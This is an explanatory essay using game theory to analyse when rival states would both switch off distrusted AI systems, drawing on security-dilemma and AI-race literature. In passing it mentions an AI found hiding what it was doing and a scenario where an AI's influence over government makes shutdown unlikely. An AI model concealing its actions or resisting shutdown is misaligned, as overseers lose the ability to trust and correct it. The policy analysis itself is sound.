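# Reassurance signals and misperceived rival preferences in decisions to switch off AI

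## What is the choice that two rivals face when each could switch off its AI?

Two rival states or companies may each run a powerful AI system that they do not fully trust. Each can switch off only its own system. Both might be relieved if both stopped, but each suspects that the other would exploit a shutdown, so neither goes first. Political scientists and economists have studied such choices since the early Cold War, mostly in relation to weapons, and they rely mainly on the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. In an assurance game, a side would stop if it could be sure that its rival would stop too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going even then. The two games can look identical from outside because either can end with both systems running.

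One scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety risks as games, involves the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose laboratories already fly prototype drones that can find and kill a target without human confirmation. Parliament and the public fear both falling behind the main rival and unleashing something that nobody can control. In the original scenario, the two states negotiate a limit on such weapons. In the variation considered here, both states already use the systems to guard their borders and computer networks, but have begun to distrust them. Each minister must decide this week whether to switch them off, and neither will learn the other's choice until afterwards.

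Four things can happen, and each gets a letter. From one minister's point of view:

- M (mutual stop): both sides switch off.
- L (lead): I continue alone, and lead.
- R (both running): neither side switches off.
- E (exposed): I stop alone, and the rival's system keeps running.

The rival faces the same four outcomes with L and E swapped, since one side's lead is the other's exposure. Most game theory texts write T, R, P and S for L, M, R and E, so their R is M here.

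People can overlook one of the four possible outcomes. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis quoted a British army memorandum from 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum's author considered what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone built one, and if both did, and favoured building. The author did not mention the possibility that neither would build.

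### Two rankings, two games

The choice depends on how each minister ranks the outcomes. In a prisoner's dilemma the order, from best to worst, is L, M, R, E. In an assurance game it is M, L, R, E. The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Jervis applied the story to armaments, ranking the outcomes from best to worst as everyone disarming, being armed while the others are not, an arms race, and being the only one without arms.

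The two orders differ in one place, the comparison of M with L, and that is enough to change what can last.

| | If the rival stops | If the rival continues | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (L, M, R, E) | Continue, since L beats M | Continue, since R beats E | R only |
| Assurance game (M, L, R, E) | Stop, since M beats L | Continue, since R beats E | M and R |

An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose both ministers have switched off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by quietly switching back on, so the joint stop is unstable. In the assurance game, a minister who switched back on would do worse, getting L instead of M, so the joint stop holds without enforcement. Unfortunately, both systems running is also stable, because a minister who switched off alone would get E instead of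 R.

As the middle column of the table shows, a side that expects its rival to continue will itself continue in either game. This causes the trouble, because neither an observer nor the two sides can tell which game the sides are playing just from seeing that both keep their systems on.

A government that is afraid of its own AI should still prefer R to E, because stopping alone removes only part of the danger. The rival's system still runs and may still go wrong, and the side that stopped must now face it undefended. If a government feared its own system so much that it would rather be exposed than have both running, and also preferred M to L, it would switch off whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

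The literature describes two further orders. If both running is the worst outcome (L, M, E, R), the game is Chicken, in which, as Jervis explained, each side tries to convince the other that it will stand firm and that the other had better give way. If a side prefers both running to both stopping (L, R, M, E), game theorists call the game Deadlock. The two sides then keep their AIs running because they want to, and no amount of trust would lead them to stop.

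### What each side knows about the other

So far the ministers have known which game they were in, but real ministers would know only their own side's ranking of the outcomes and have to guess the rival's. Economists call this private information, and they usually handle it by sorting players into types. A trustworthy type prefers M to L, meaning it would rather both sides stop than continue alone. An untrustworthy type prefers L to M. "Trustworthy" here refers only to that preference. A trustworthy government may be secretive, unpleasant and heavily armed, and it will still keep its AI running if it expects the other side to do so.

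A joint stop can last on its own only if both rivals are trustworthy. If either is untrustworthy, it continues whatever happens, the other does best to continue too, and they end at R.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) models this choice by setting M at 1 and R at 0. Leading alone is worth g, and being exposed is worth −l, where l is greater than zero. A "normal" player has g below 1. The order M, L, R, E requires g to be between 0 and 1, but the paper also allows negative g, which makes leading alone worse than both running and leaves the two stable outcomes unchanged. A "bad" player always takes the hostile action, as a player with prisoner's dilemma preferences would, and raising g above 1 in the same table would produce those preferences. A rival who can be reassured may therefore differ from one who cannot only in how much they value leading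 alone. Each player assigns some probability to the other being bad. If either player's probability is high enough, given the payoffs, the game's only equilibrium is for both to take the hostile action, even when both are normal.

They also distinguish three kinds of ignorance that people conflate in ordinary speech. Mistrust is uncertainty about the rival's preferences or capabilities, such as whether the rival wants a joint stop. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the rival does, which could leave the minister unsure whether the rival's system is really off. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how far it currently trusts you. For example, the minister may not know whether the rival has noticed that the minister's own system is off. A satellite might help with misperception, but it can't show what the rival prefers.

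Much of the older work assumed away the first worry. Branislav Slantchev, reviewing Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), noted that analyses of cooperation between states usually start from prisoner's dilemma preferences. Under those preferences every state is untrustworthy, so none can be wrongly suspected and a signal of good intentions would reveal nothing.

### The security dilemma

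The classic explanation for why two governments that mean no harm might suspect each other is the security dilemma, a term that John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). When no authority stands above groups that might attack one another, even groups that aren't greedy gather power to protect themselves from the rest. That makes the rest less safe, so they prepare for the worst, and what Herz called the "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins.

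The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea in the same year by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, he wrote that each side sees only the enemy's sins during the fighting. Historians looking back long afterwards often find two parties who were each half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other too proud, caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, argue that the two men differed over the source of the fear. For Herz, the fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while for Butterfield it grew from people's inability to see how their own peaceful motives could look threatening to others.

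Butterfield and Herz also disagreed about whether leaders could overcome mutual suspicion. Butterfield thought they could not, according to Nicholas Wheeler's *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'* (2008), while Herz believed that two adversaries could come to recognise each other's hostile behaviour as a defensive response to their own. If Butterfield was right, two trustworthy governments with dangerous AI systems will keep running them, whatever signals they send each other.

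Jervis treated the security dilemma as something that varies rather than as a universal condition. In his basic example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened any other state with a coast, colonies or trade. He argued that two variables determine whether making one side safer must make another less safe.

The first variable is whether others can tell defence from offence. Fortifications can't be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that relies on them shows that it is not planning an invasion. Where the distinction is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another, and they get some warning when a state starts buying offensive weapons. The second variable is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which depends on whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack and whether it helps to strike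 first. In the worst of Jervis's four possible worlds, offensive and defensive weapons are indistinguishable and the attacker has the advantage, so even a state that wants only to keep what it has must behave like an aggressor. Leaders' beliefs about these variables can matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 most leaders thought that attack had the advantage and hurried to mobilise first, but trenches and machine guns turned out to favour defence.

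The ministers' AI does badly on the first variable. A system that can find the holes in its own side's networks can presumably find the holes in the rival's, so the rival learns little from being told that the system is there for protection. It also means that neither minister can switch off the threat without losing the protection, which is a large part of why E is so frightening. The second variable depends on what a rival could do during a short period when only its own system is running. If it could do permanent damage, very few governments would risk E.

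Not everyone accepts Jervis's scheme. Booth and Wheeler report the strategists' standard reply that a shield is part of an attack when its owner also carries a sword. Critics at home and abroad have seen American missile defence this way. Jervis knew this objection and answered it with a remark by Sir John Simon, a British foreign secretary between the wars, that there can be territory clearly on either side of a line even when the line isn't a fine one. Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers are always under the security dilemma, regardless of military technology, and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. If he is right, better defences will do little to bring two great powers to a joint stop.

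### Switching off is not pausing

Almost all of this theory is about acquiring weapons, and most published models of AI rivalry are about the similar choice of how fast, or how carefully, to develop the next system. Unlike a side that pauses development, a side that switches off a running system gives up something it already has, which changes the payoffs in at least three ways.

A rival that switches off its AI immediately loses services it already uses, which may include guarding networks, routing supplies or running half of a company's business. A pause gives up only improvements that nobody has yet. The loss of existing services makes M less attractive and E worse.

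Restarting, however, may be quick. A laboratory that pauses for a year can fall a year behind, but a system that is only switched off could in principle be running again within hours or days if the hardware and staff are still in place. A minister who can restart quickly risks less by stopping first. Jervis argued that when being exploited does little harm, a side can wait to see what the other does before choosing. But the rival can restart quickly too, which makes it easier to break a joint stop.

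Switching off a model also does not delete the files that contain it, and other copies may be running on machines that the government does not control. So a side can switch off its AI in good faith without removing the danger, and its rival has reason to question what the shutdown actually stopped.

The pause models can still be useful, but their numbers and conclusions do not simply carry over to decisions to switch off AI. The proposal that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, for instance, is about what gets built. Under it, the United States and China would agree on a "verified slowdown" that would stretch development over perhaps a decade. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is also about what gets built, since it concerns a moratorium on superintelligence.

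*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a side's security is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is positive and measures the rivalry. A side that pauses alone does lose security, but the formula has no term for the danger from one's own AI. L must therefore beat M whatever value ψ takes, so the set-up rules out an assurance game before the analysis starts. (If ψ is below 1, the formula alone does not even give a prisoner's dilemma, because two equal rivals who slow down together both lose security, which is Deadlock.) The paper ranks capability above safety because defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment, an AI's pursuit of aims its makers did not intend, is a prospective one. That reasoning may be adequate for a system that has not been built, but it fits much less well once the system is running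 and has begun to frighten its owners.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and neither choice switches anything off. The payoffs in a single round are 2.4 for L, 2 for R, 1 for M and 0.6 for E, so each round alone is a Deadlock. The whole race becomes a dilemma because unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Before accounting for that risk, the total expected payoff is 59 for mutual safety and 68 for mutual recklessness, so mutual safety is better once the risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent.

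Shutdowns of running systems appear mainly in scenarios. In the "Slowdown" ending of AI 2027, a detailed story about the near future, the leading American company finds that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), puts two competitors only one month behind that company, which makes E much easier to imagine. In the other ending of AI 2027, the AI has so much influence over the US government that a shutdown is very unlikely, whatever the rival does.

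## When would both sides prefer to stop?

Writers on AI disagree about whether real rivals rank M above L. Some call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, while others call it an assurance game, often using the term "trust dilemma". In most of their models, "stopping" means holding back development rather than switching AI off, so the payoffs must be changed before the models apply to the two ministers.

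### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the usual argument for racing to argue against it. Americans who want to race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, tend to assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. They also assume that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what a race would then be like.

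Building artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone would be extremely dangerous. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack the builder's data centres while it still could. Losing control of the ASI would be a catastrophe for its owner, because a system able to overwhelm the world's armies could also defeat the owner's. Loss of control would also be more likely, because only a very sudden jump in ability would produce such a military advantage, and a sudden jump would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controlled ASI would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather nobody built ASI than build it alone.

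Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for M, 2 for L, 1 for R and 0 for E. (The printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and going ahead is worth 2p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability at which stopping is worth the risk. Because it is very low, they think the checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

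But the threshold is low only because E is a single point below R, which fits poorly with the paper's own premise. If ASI gives a decisive advantage, a state that holds back alone ends up at its rival's mercy, which the paper treats as a worst case. If E is −20 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold rises to 21/29, or 72 percent. This is still an assurance game, but each side needs a lot of trust in the other.

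The step from "racing is dangerous" to "M beats L" also depends heavily on the assumption about survival. A state that wants only to survive gains little from ASI once it is sure nobody else will build it, but a state that wants to dominate might accept the danger. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read that could reasonably wonder which kind of state the United States is.

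One of the paper's examples shows how a trustworthy state can still build ASI. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, although it would have held back if it had been sure that China would too.

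### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, set up a model that can produce either game. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them is certain to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. The four outcomes are then worth:

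- M = 0.5A + 0.5B
- L = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- E = xA + (1 − x)B − c

L exceeds M by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B) and an assurance game when c is greater. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the boundary is c = 24.

R beats E by (0.5 − x)(A − B) however large c is, because a country that holds back alone still suffers c. So no level of danger would lead a country in this model to hold back first. The trust threshold, which is how sure a country must be that the other will hold back before it does the same, is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. With the same numbers, the threshold is 80 percent when c is 30 and still 50 percent when c is 48. Even after a prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, two rivals may not trust each other enough to stop.

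RAND's title is stronger than its result. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the advantage from speed outweighs the shared danger, and Katzke and Futerman think the danger is greater. In the RAND model, both countries also have the same information and the same view of the risks, so neither can mistake the other for untrustworthy. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Holding back is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when the steady pace brings large benefits in the meantime. It gets harder as AGI approaches, which is when it would matter most.

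### How likely does doom have to be?

Commentators have had much the same argument in terms of the probability of doom. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to two sceptics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable" because breaking out of an agreement would be so easy and tempting. Hunter Ash argued that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas making AGI is the same act as firing it. Ash concluded that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

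The essay replies that the threshold depends on how bad doom is relative to how good winning is. A side that builds alone either wins or brings doom on everyone. If a mutual pause is worth zero and doom is k times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than a mutual pause once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k). Ash's threshold of 50 percent is right if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

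How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this calculation, because neither side loses to a rival in M and only the other side loses in L. This answers Ash on which game is being played. But the fear of losing lowers E, which raises the trust threshold, as the change to Katzke and Futerman's table showed. Someone who shares Ash's fear may therefore have good reason to keep going even in an assurance game.

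Ash's point is a weaker objection to switching off an AI that already exists. A side that switches off its AI still owns it and can restart it, provided that side learns in time that the rival cheated and the rival hasn't already disabled the AI.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe relations between the United States and China as a stag hunt. In their version, however, cooperating brings commercial gains and helps avoid mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the other. Each government could want these benefits and still prefer to be the only one with its AI running.

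### How bad does a disaster have to be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, goes furthest in working out where the boundaries lie. Two states each choose to race towards ASI or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. If a pausing state wins, there is none. Four other quantities matter:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
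- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe win is 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what building ASI requires. When σ is small, a slightly more capable state almost always wins.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the gap Δ is zero. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

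Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. A state that races alone wins about 82 percent of the time, and its pausing rival about 18 percent. The payoffs are:

- M = 0.5
- L = 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)
- R = 0.425 − 0.15C
- E = 0.182 − 0.1226C

When C reaches about 1.6, the payoff from racing while the other state pauses (L) drops below the payoff from pausing together (M). When C reaches about 8.9, the payoff from both racing (R) drops below the payoff from pausing while the other races (E). Each state races whatever the other does if C is below 1.6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and pauses whatever the other does if C is above 8.9. In between, lack of trust is the only obstacle, because each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same.

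The width of that band depends heavily on the other numbers. The first three rows below use settings that Roussel and colleagues charted. The last row uses the same formulas with a 5 percent risk.

| σ | W | Catastrophe risk from racing | Trust is the obstacle when C is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 15% | 0.8 and 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 15% | 0.8 and 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 |

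More uncertainty lowers and narrows the band because speed then gives less of an advantage. At σ = 0.2, a side that races alone wins only 68 percent of the time, so racing is less tempting and pausing alone is less risky.

The paper calls the range below the band Preemption, the band itself Trust and the range above it Safe Harmony. A fourth range, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. With σ at 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win an even contest 88 percent of the time. If C is 2 or 3, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races anyway because that is its best chance of catching up. The formulas also imply that the Trust range disappears once the frontrunner would win an even contest more than about 79 percent of the time at σ = 0.1, or 64 percent at σ = 0.2. Reassurance therefore mainly helps rivals who are nearly level. When rivals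 are unequal, the laggard is the side that needs persuading, and it may be racing because it actually prefers to.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the same model by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, cites current investment and competitive rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they stand to lose. The essay may be right, but governments inside the trust band would also invest heavily and talk about winning if they expected their rivals to race.

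### When each side has its own C

The model uses the same C for both states and treats it as public knowledge. In practice, each government has its own estimate, which the other can't see. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters, new AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. But this is better evidence of what researchers and voters think than of what any leader privately believes.

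Suppose σ is 0.1 and both governments privately put C at 4. For each, M is worth 0.5, L about 0.20, R about −0.18 and E about −0.31, so both are well inside the band and would prefer to pause together. Now suppose each thinks the other puts C at 1. A government with C at 1 would race whatever the other did, so each expects the other to race, and the best reply is to race too. Both end up with about −0.18 instead of 0.5. Each also sees the other racing, which is what it would expect from a government that wasn't very worried.

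Roussel and colleagues leave beliefs of this kind to future work, though they are most of the problem for two rivals who both want to stop. The same goes for σ. If two governments agree on how bad a catastrophe would be (C = 1.2), the one that is confident about how to build ASI (σ = 0.1) will race regardless, while the less confident one (σ = 0.2) would pause if its rival did.

A government in the band doesn't need to learn its rival's exact C. Knowing that the rival is above the band is enough, because such a rival will pause whatever the government does, and the government's best reply is to pause too.

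### From pausing to switching off

The 15 percent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction itself are nearer 5 percent, and using 5 percent shrinks the band by more than half, as the last row of the table shows. The risk figure also determines how much speed a racing state gains, so in this model a more dangerous race is automatically a faster one. That might be true of skipped safety tests, but there is no obvious reason it should hold for systems that are already running.

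A bigger difficulty is that the model treats a mutual pause as a slower, safer contest that one state still wins, which is not what happens when two ministers switch off their systems. M is worth 0.5 because each state has an even chance of a safe victory after both pause, and a state that pauses alone keeps an 18 percent chance.

A rough adaptation of the model keeps W at 1 and supposes that a joint shutdown, or two systems running without a disaster, is worth 0.5 to each side. A side whose system runs alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, which still has a 15 percent chance. L then falls below M when C passes about 2.3. If the danger stays at 15 percent whether one system or two are running, no value of C would make a side stop alone, because it would give up its protection without reducing the danger.

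Suppose instead that each system has a separate 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Running both then carries a risk of about 28 percent, and switching one off cuts it to 15 percent. A side would stop on its own once C passed about 2.8, so lack of trust would be the obstacle only when C is between 2.3 and 2.8. These numbers are only illustrative, but they give a government reason to ask whether its own AI adds to the danger or whether the rival's AI would create the same danger anyway. If its own AI adds to the danger, the government may have good reason to switch it off without waiting for anyone.

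### Companies, successors and second chances

The models represent each side as one decision-maker, but in the war games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, states more often raced through companies than directly. The people running those companies may have different payoffs from everybody else. Katja Grace, who studies AI risks, argued in a 2023 essay in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people but might matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents face elections every four years. A minister who puts C at 4 may have a contractor or a successor who puts it at 1, and a rival would have to worry about that person too.

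In most of these models, both sides also choose only once, while real rivals can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. This model too has three ranges of risk. At low risk the firms can only race, in the middle they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk permanent racing is no longer stable.

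In one of the middle-range examples, a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that always races earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both racing. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival finds out. Systems already too capable for current safety methods also stay dangerous during a pause, which is an argument for switching them off rather than just stopping development.

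The same economists' *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes closer to the problem of trust. In its model, stopping is permanent, although a firm keeps using whatever it has already built. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each immediately sees when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, they always stop by a certain point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and follow.

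That confidence fails if the rival might be a type that never stops. When each firm thinks this likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. When trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and both outcomes are stable. Two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever only when trust is high. Seeing the rival's choice sooner can make things worse when trust is moderate, because a firm that expects to find out quickly whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and let the rival stop first.

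## How can two rivals who both want to stop keep going?

Suppose both ministers privately prefer a joint shutdown to any other outcome. Each will still stop only if the rival seems likely enough to stop too, and how likely that must be depends on the payoffs.

### How much trust is enough?

Let p be the probability that the rival switches off. A minister who stops gets M if the rival stops and E if it doesn't, so stopping is worth pM + (1 − p)E on average. Continuing is worth pL + (1 − p)R. Stopping is at least as good when p(M − L) is at least (1 − p)(R − E), which rearranges to:

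p ≥ (R − E) / [(M − L) + (R − E)]

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. It depends on how much a minister loses from each of two possible mistakes: R − E from stopping when the rival continues, and M − L from continuing when the rival would have stopped.

| M | L | R | E | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0 | −10 | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | −10 | 10/18 = 0.56 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

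In the first row, the minister only slightly prefers a joint shutdown to leading alone, and being exposed would be a disaster. The minister would therefore stop only if the rival seemed at least five times as likely to stop as to continue.

In the second row, leading alone is much less attractive, which could happen if engineers found that the minister's own AI had been hiding what it was doing. But L probably wouldn't fall without R falling too, because an AI that is more dangerous when it runs alone is presumably more dangerous when both run. If R also fell by 6, to −6, the threshold would be 4/12, or 0.33.

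In the third row, leading alone is as tempting as at the start, but being exposed does much less damage. Perhaps the country can now defend its networks without the AI, or can restart the AI within hours of catching the rival cheating. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited most strongly drove the security dilemma. In the stag hunt, a hunter who likes venison and trusts the others may still chase the rabbit if a day without food means starving.

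A side can also lower its rival's threshold. Jervis noted that around 1960 some American analysts wanted the Soviet Union to have missiles that could survive an attack, because a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, a minister who wants a joint shutdown should want the rival to be able to manage without its AI.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the same threshold and point out that each side has to trust the other. Suppose everybody knows that minister A is trustworthy, but A thinks that minister B probably isn't. A continues. B knows about A's suspicion, expects A to continue, and so continues too, despite having no doubts about what A wants.

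The threshold is about what the rival will do, but people usually ask what sort of rival it is. The two questions have the same answer only if a trustworthy rival always stops and an untrustworthy one never does. That assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is often wrong. If a trustworthy rival is so afraid that it stops only 40 percent of the time, even a minister who is certain that the rival is trustworthy has a p of 0.40, which is below every threshold in the table.

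### Fearing the other side's fear

The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In a later printing, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Either might fire purely in self-defence.

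The ministers can get stuck in the same way. Suppose A is certain that B would rather stop together, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B distrusts A and will keep going. A continues. B may be thinking exactly the same about A. Each is then right about what the other wants and wrong about what the other believes. (In what the psychologist Scott Plous called a perceptual dilemma, each side is wrong about what the other wants.)

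To correct this second-order mistake, B needs to reassure A that B trusts A. Telling A that B wants a joint shutdown does little good, since A already believes it. Jervis similarly wrote that a state will want to convince its rival that it expects the rival to cooperate.

Schelling asked whether such fears multiply, so that a small chance of attack grows as each side worries about the other's worries. In his first model, they don't. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by accident, and both sides know both chances.

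If each side's chance is 20 percent, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises to 80 percent, attacking is worth 0.1 to the other side and holding back is worth −0.14, so the other side attacks. The first side expects this and attacks too. The boundary is 50 percent, which matches the trust threshold formula. Both sides can see whether the basic danger is enough to make one of them attack, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing to that danger.

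The result depends on the two chances being common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) contrasts this with shared knowledge, which stops after some number of steps and so always leaves room for doubt at the next one. Two governments with secret intelligence assessments of each other are unlikely to get past the first step or two.

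Fears can multiply when neither side knows the other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* models players who differ in how keen they are to arm. Nearly all would be happiest if nobody armed, and only a small fraction would arm whatever the other did. Under some conditions, an arms race is still certain.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 5 percent of governments would always keep their AI running, 10 percent have a trust threshold of 0.96, 25 percent have a threshold of 0.90, and 60 percent have a threshold of 0.70. No government knows which kind its rival is.

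The chance that a rival will stop is at most 95 percent, so the governments that need a 96 percent chance continue. That leaves at most 85 percent of governments that might stop, which is too few for those that need a 90 percent chance, so they continue too. At most 60 percent might then stop, which is too few for the last group. Every AI stays on, although 95 percent of the governments would prefer a joint shutdown.

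Schelling also found that fears can feed on each other through nervousness or through warning systems. If the householder's and the burglar's hands each shake more as the other man looks more frightened, a shot becomes more likely although neither has decided to fire. Warning systems can have the same effect without anyone being nervous. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but sounds more false alarms, each of which might start a war. When one side makes its system more sensitive, the other has more to fear from false alarms and may make its own more sensitive too. Both can end up worse off than if they had agreed to use less sensitive systems.

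A minister who has switched off an AI would face much the same problem in deciding when to switch it back on. Restarting at the slightest sign of cheating protects well, but the sign will sometimes be wrong. The rival will know this and may want an equally quick trigger. Agreeing on slower triggers would be difficult, because each side's real trigger is a decision it has not yet made. Schelling suggested that a richer side might therefore pay to improve its rival's warning system.

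### How suspicion grows

So far each minister's opinion of the rival has stayed fixed. Once opinions respond to what the rival does, a spiral can begin. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds on itself, and complains that Jervis never specified its parts.

Jervis contrasted the deterrence model with what he called the spiral model. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor who doubts that its opponent will stand firm, so concessions invite attack. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, and firmness frightens a rival that meant no harm. A minister who sees the rival's AI still running should, under the deterrence model, keep their own system on and make sure the rival knows it, but under the spiral model should reassure the rival.

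Acemoglu and Wolitzky turn the deterrence model into a game between an attacker with prisoner's dilemma preferences and a defender who wants to match whatever the attacker does. The attacker moves first. If the defender sees the move perfectly, the attacker holds back, because attacking would bring R rather than L. So even an untrustworthy rival might switch off if it had to choose first and knew the other side would see its choice and copy it. If the defender sometimes mistakes restraint for an attack, both attacks and retaliation happen some of the time, and they become more frequent as the mistakes do.

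Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that spirals can occur without the psychological bias that scholars had often used to explain them. In Kydd's model of an arms race, a state may be greedy or may only want security, and either kind may be trusting or fearful. A fearful state that only wants security may build weapons, as a greedy one would. An observer who sees the weapons is therefore right to become more suspicious, even though the builder may only be frightened.

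For example, suppose minister A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is trustworthy. A trustworthy B is frightened and continues 60 percent of the time, while an untrustworthy B always continues. Of 100 such rivals, 42 of the 70 trustworthy ones would continue, as would all 30 untrustworthy ones. So if B continues, the chance that it is trustworthy falls to 42 in 72, or 58 percent. If B faces the same decision again and still continues, the chance falls to 46 percent.

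If the ministers could set a date for a joint shutdown on which a trustworthy rival would certainly stop, the threshold would be 0.56 with the payoffs in the second row of the table. A's trust would have been high enough at the start and just high enough after one disappointment, but after two it is too low. A has reasoned correctly, and B may have wanted to stop all along.

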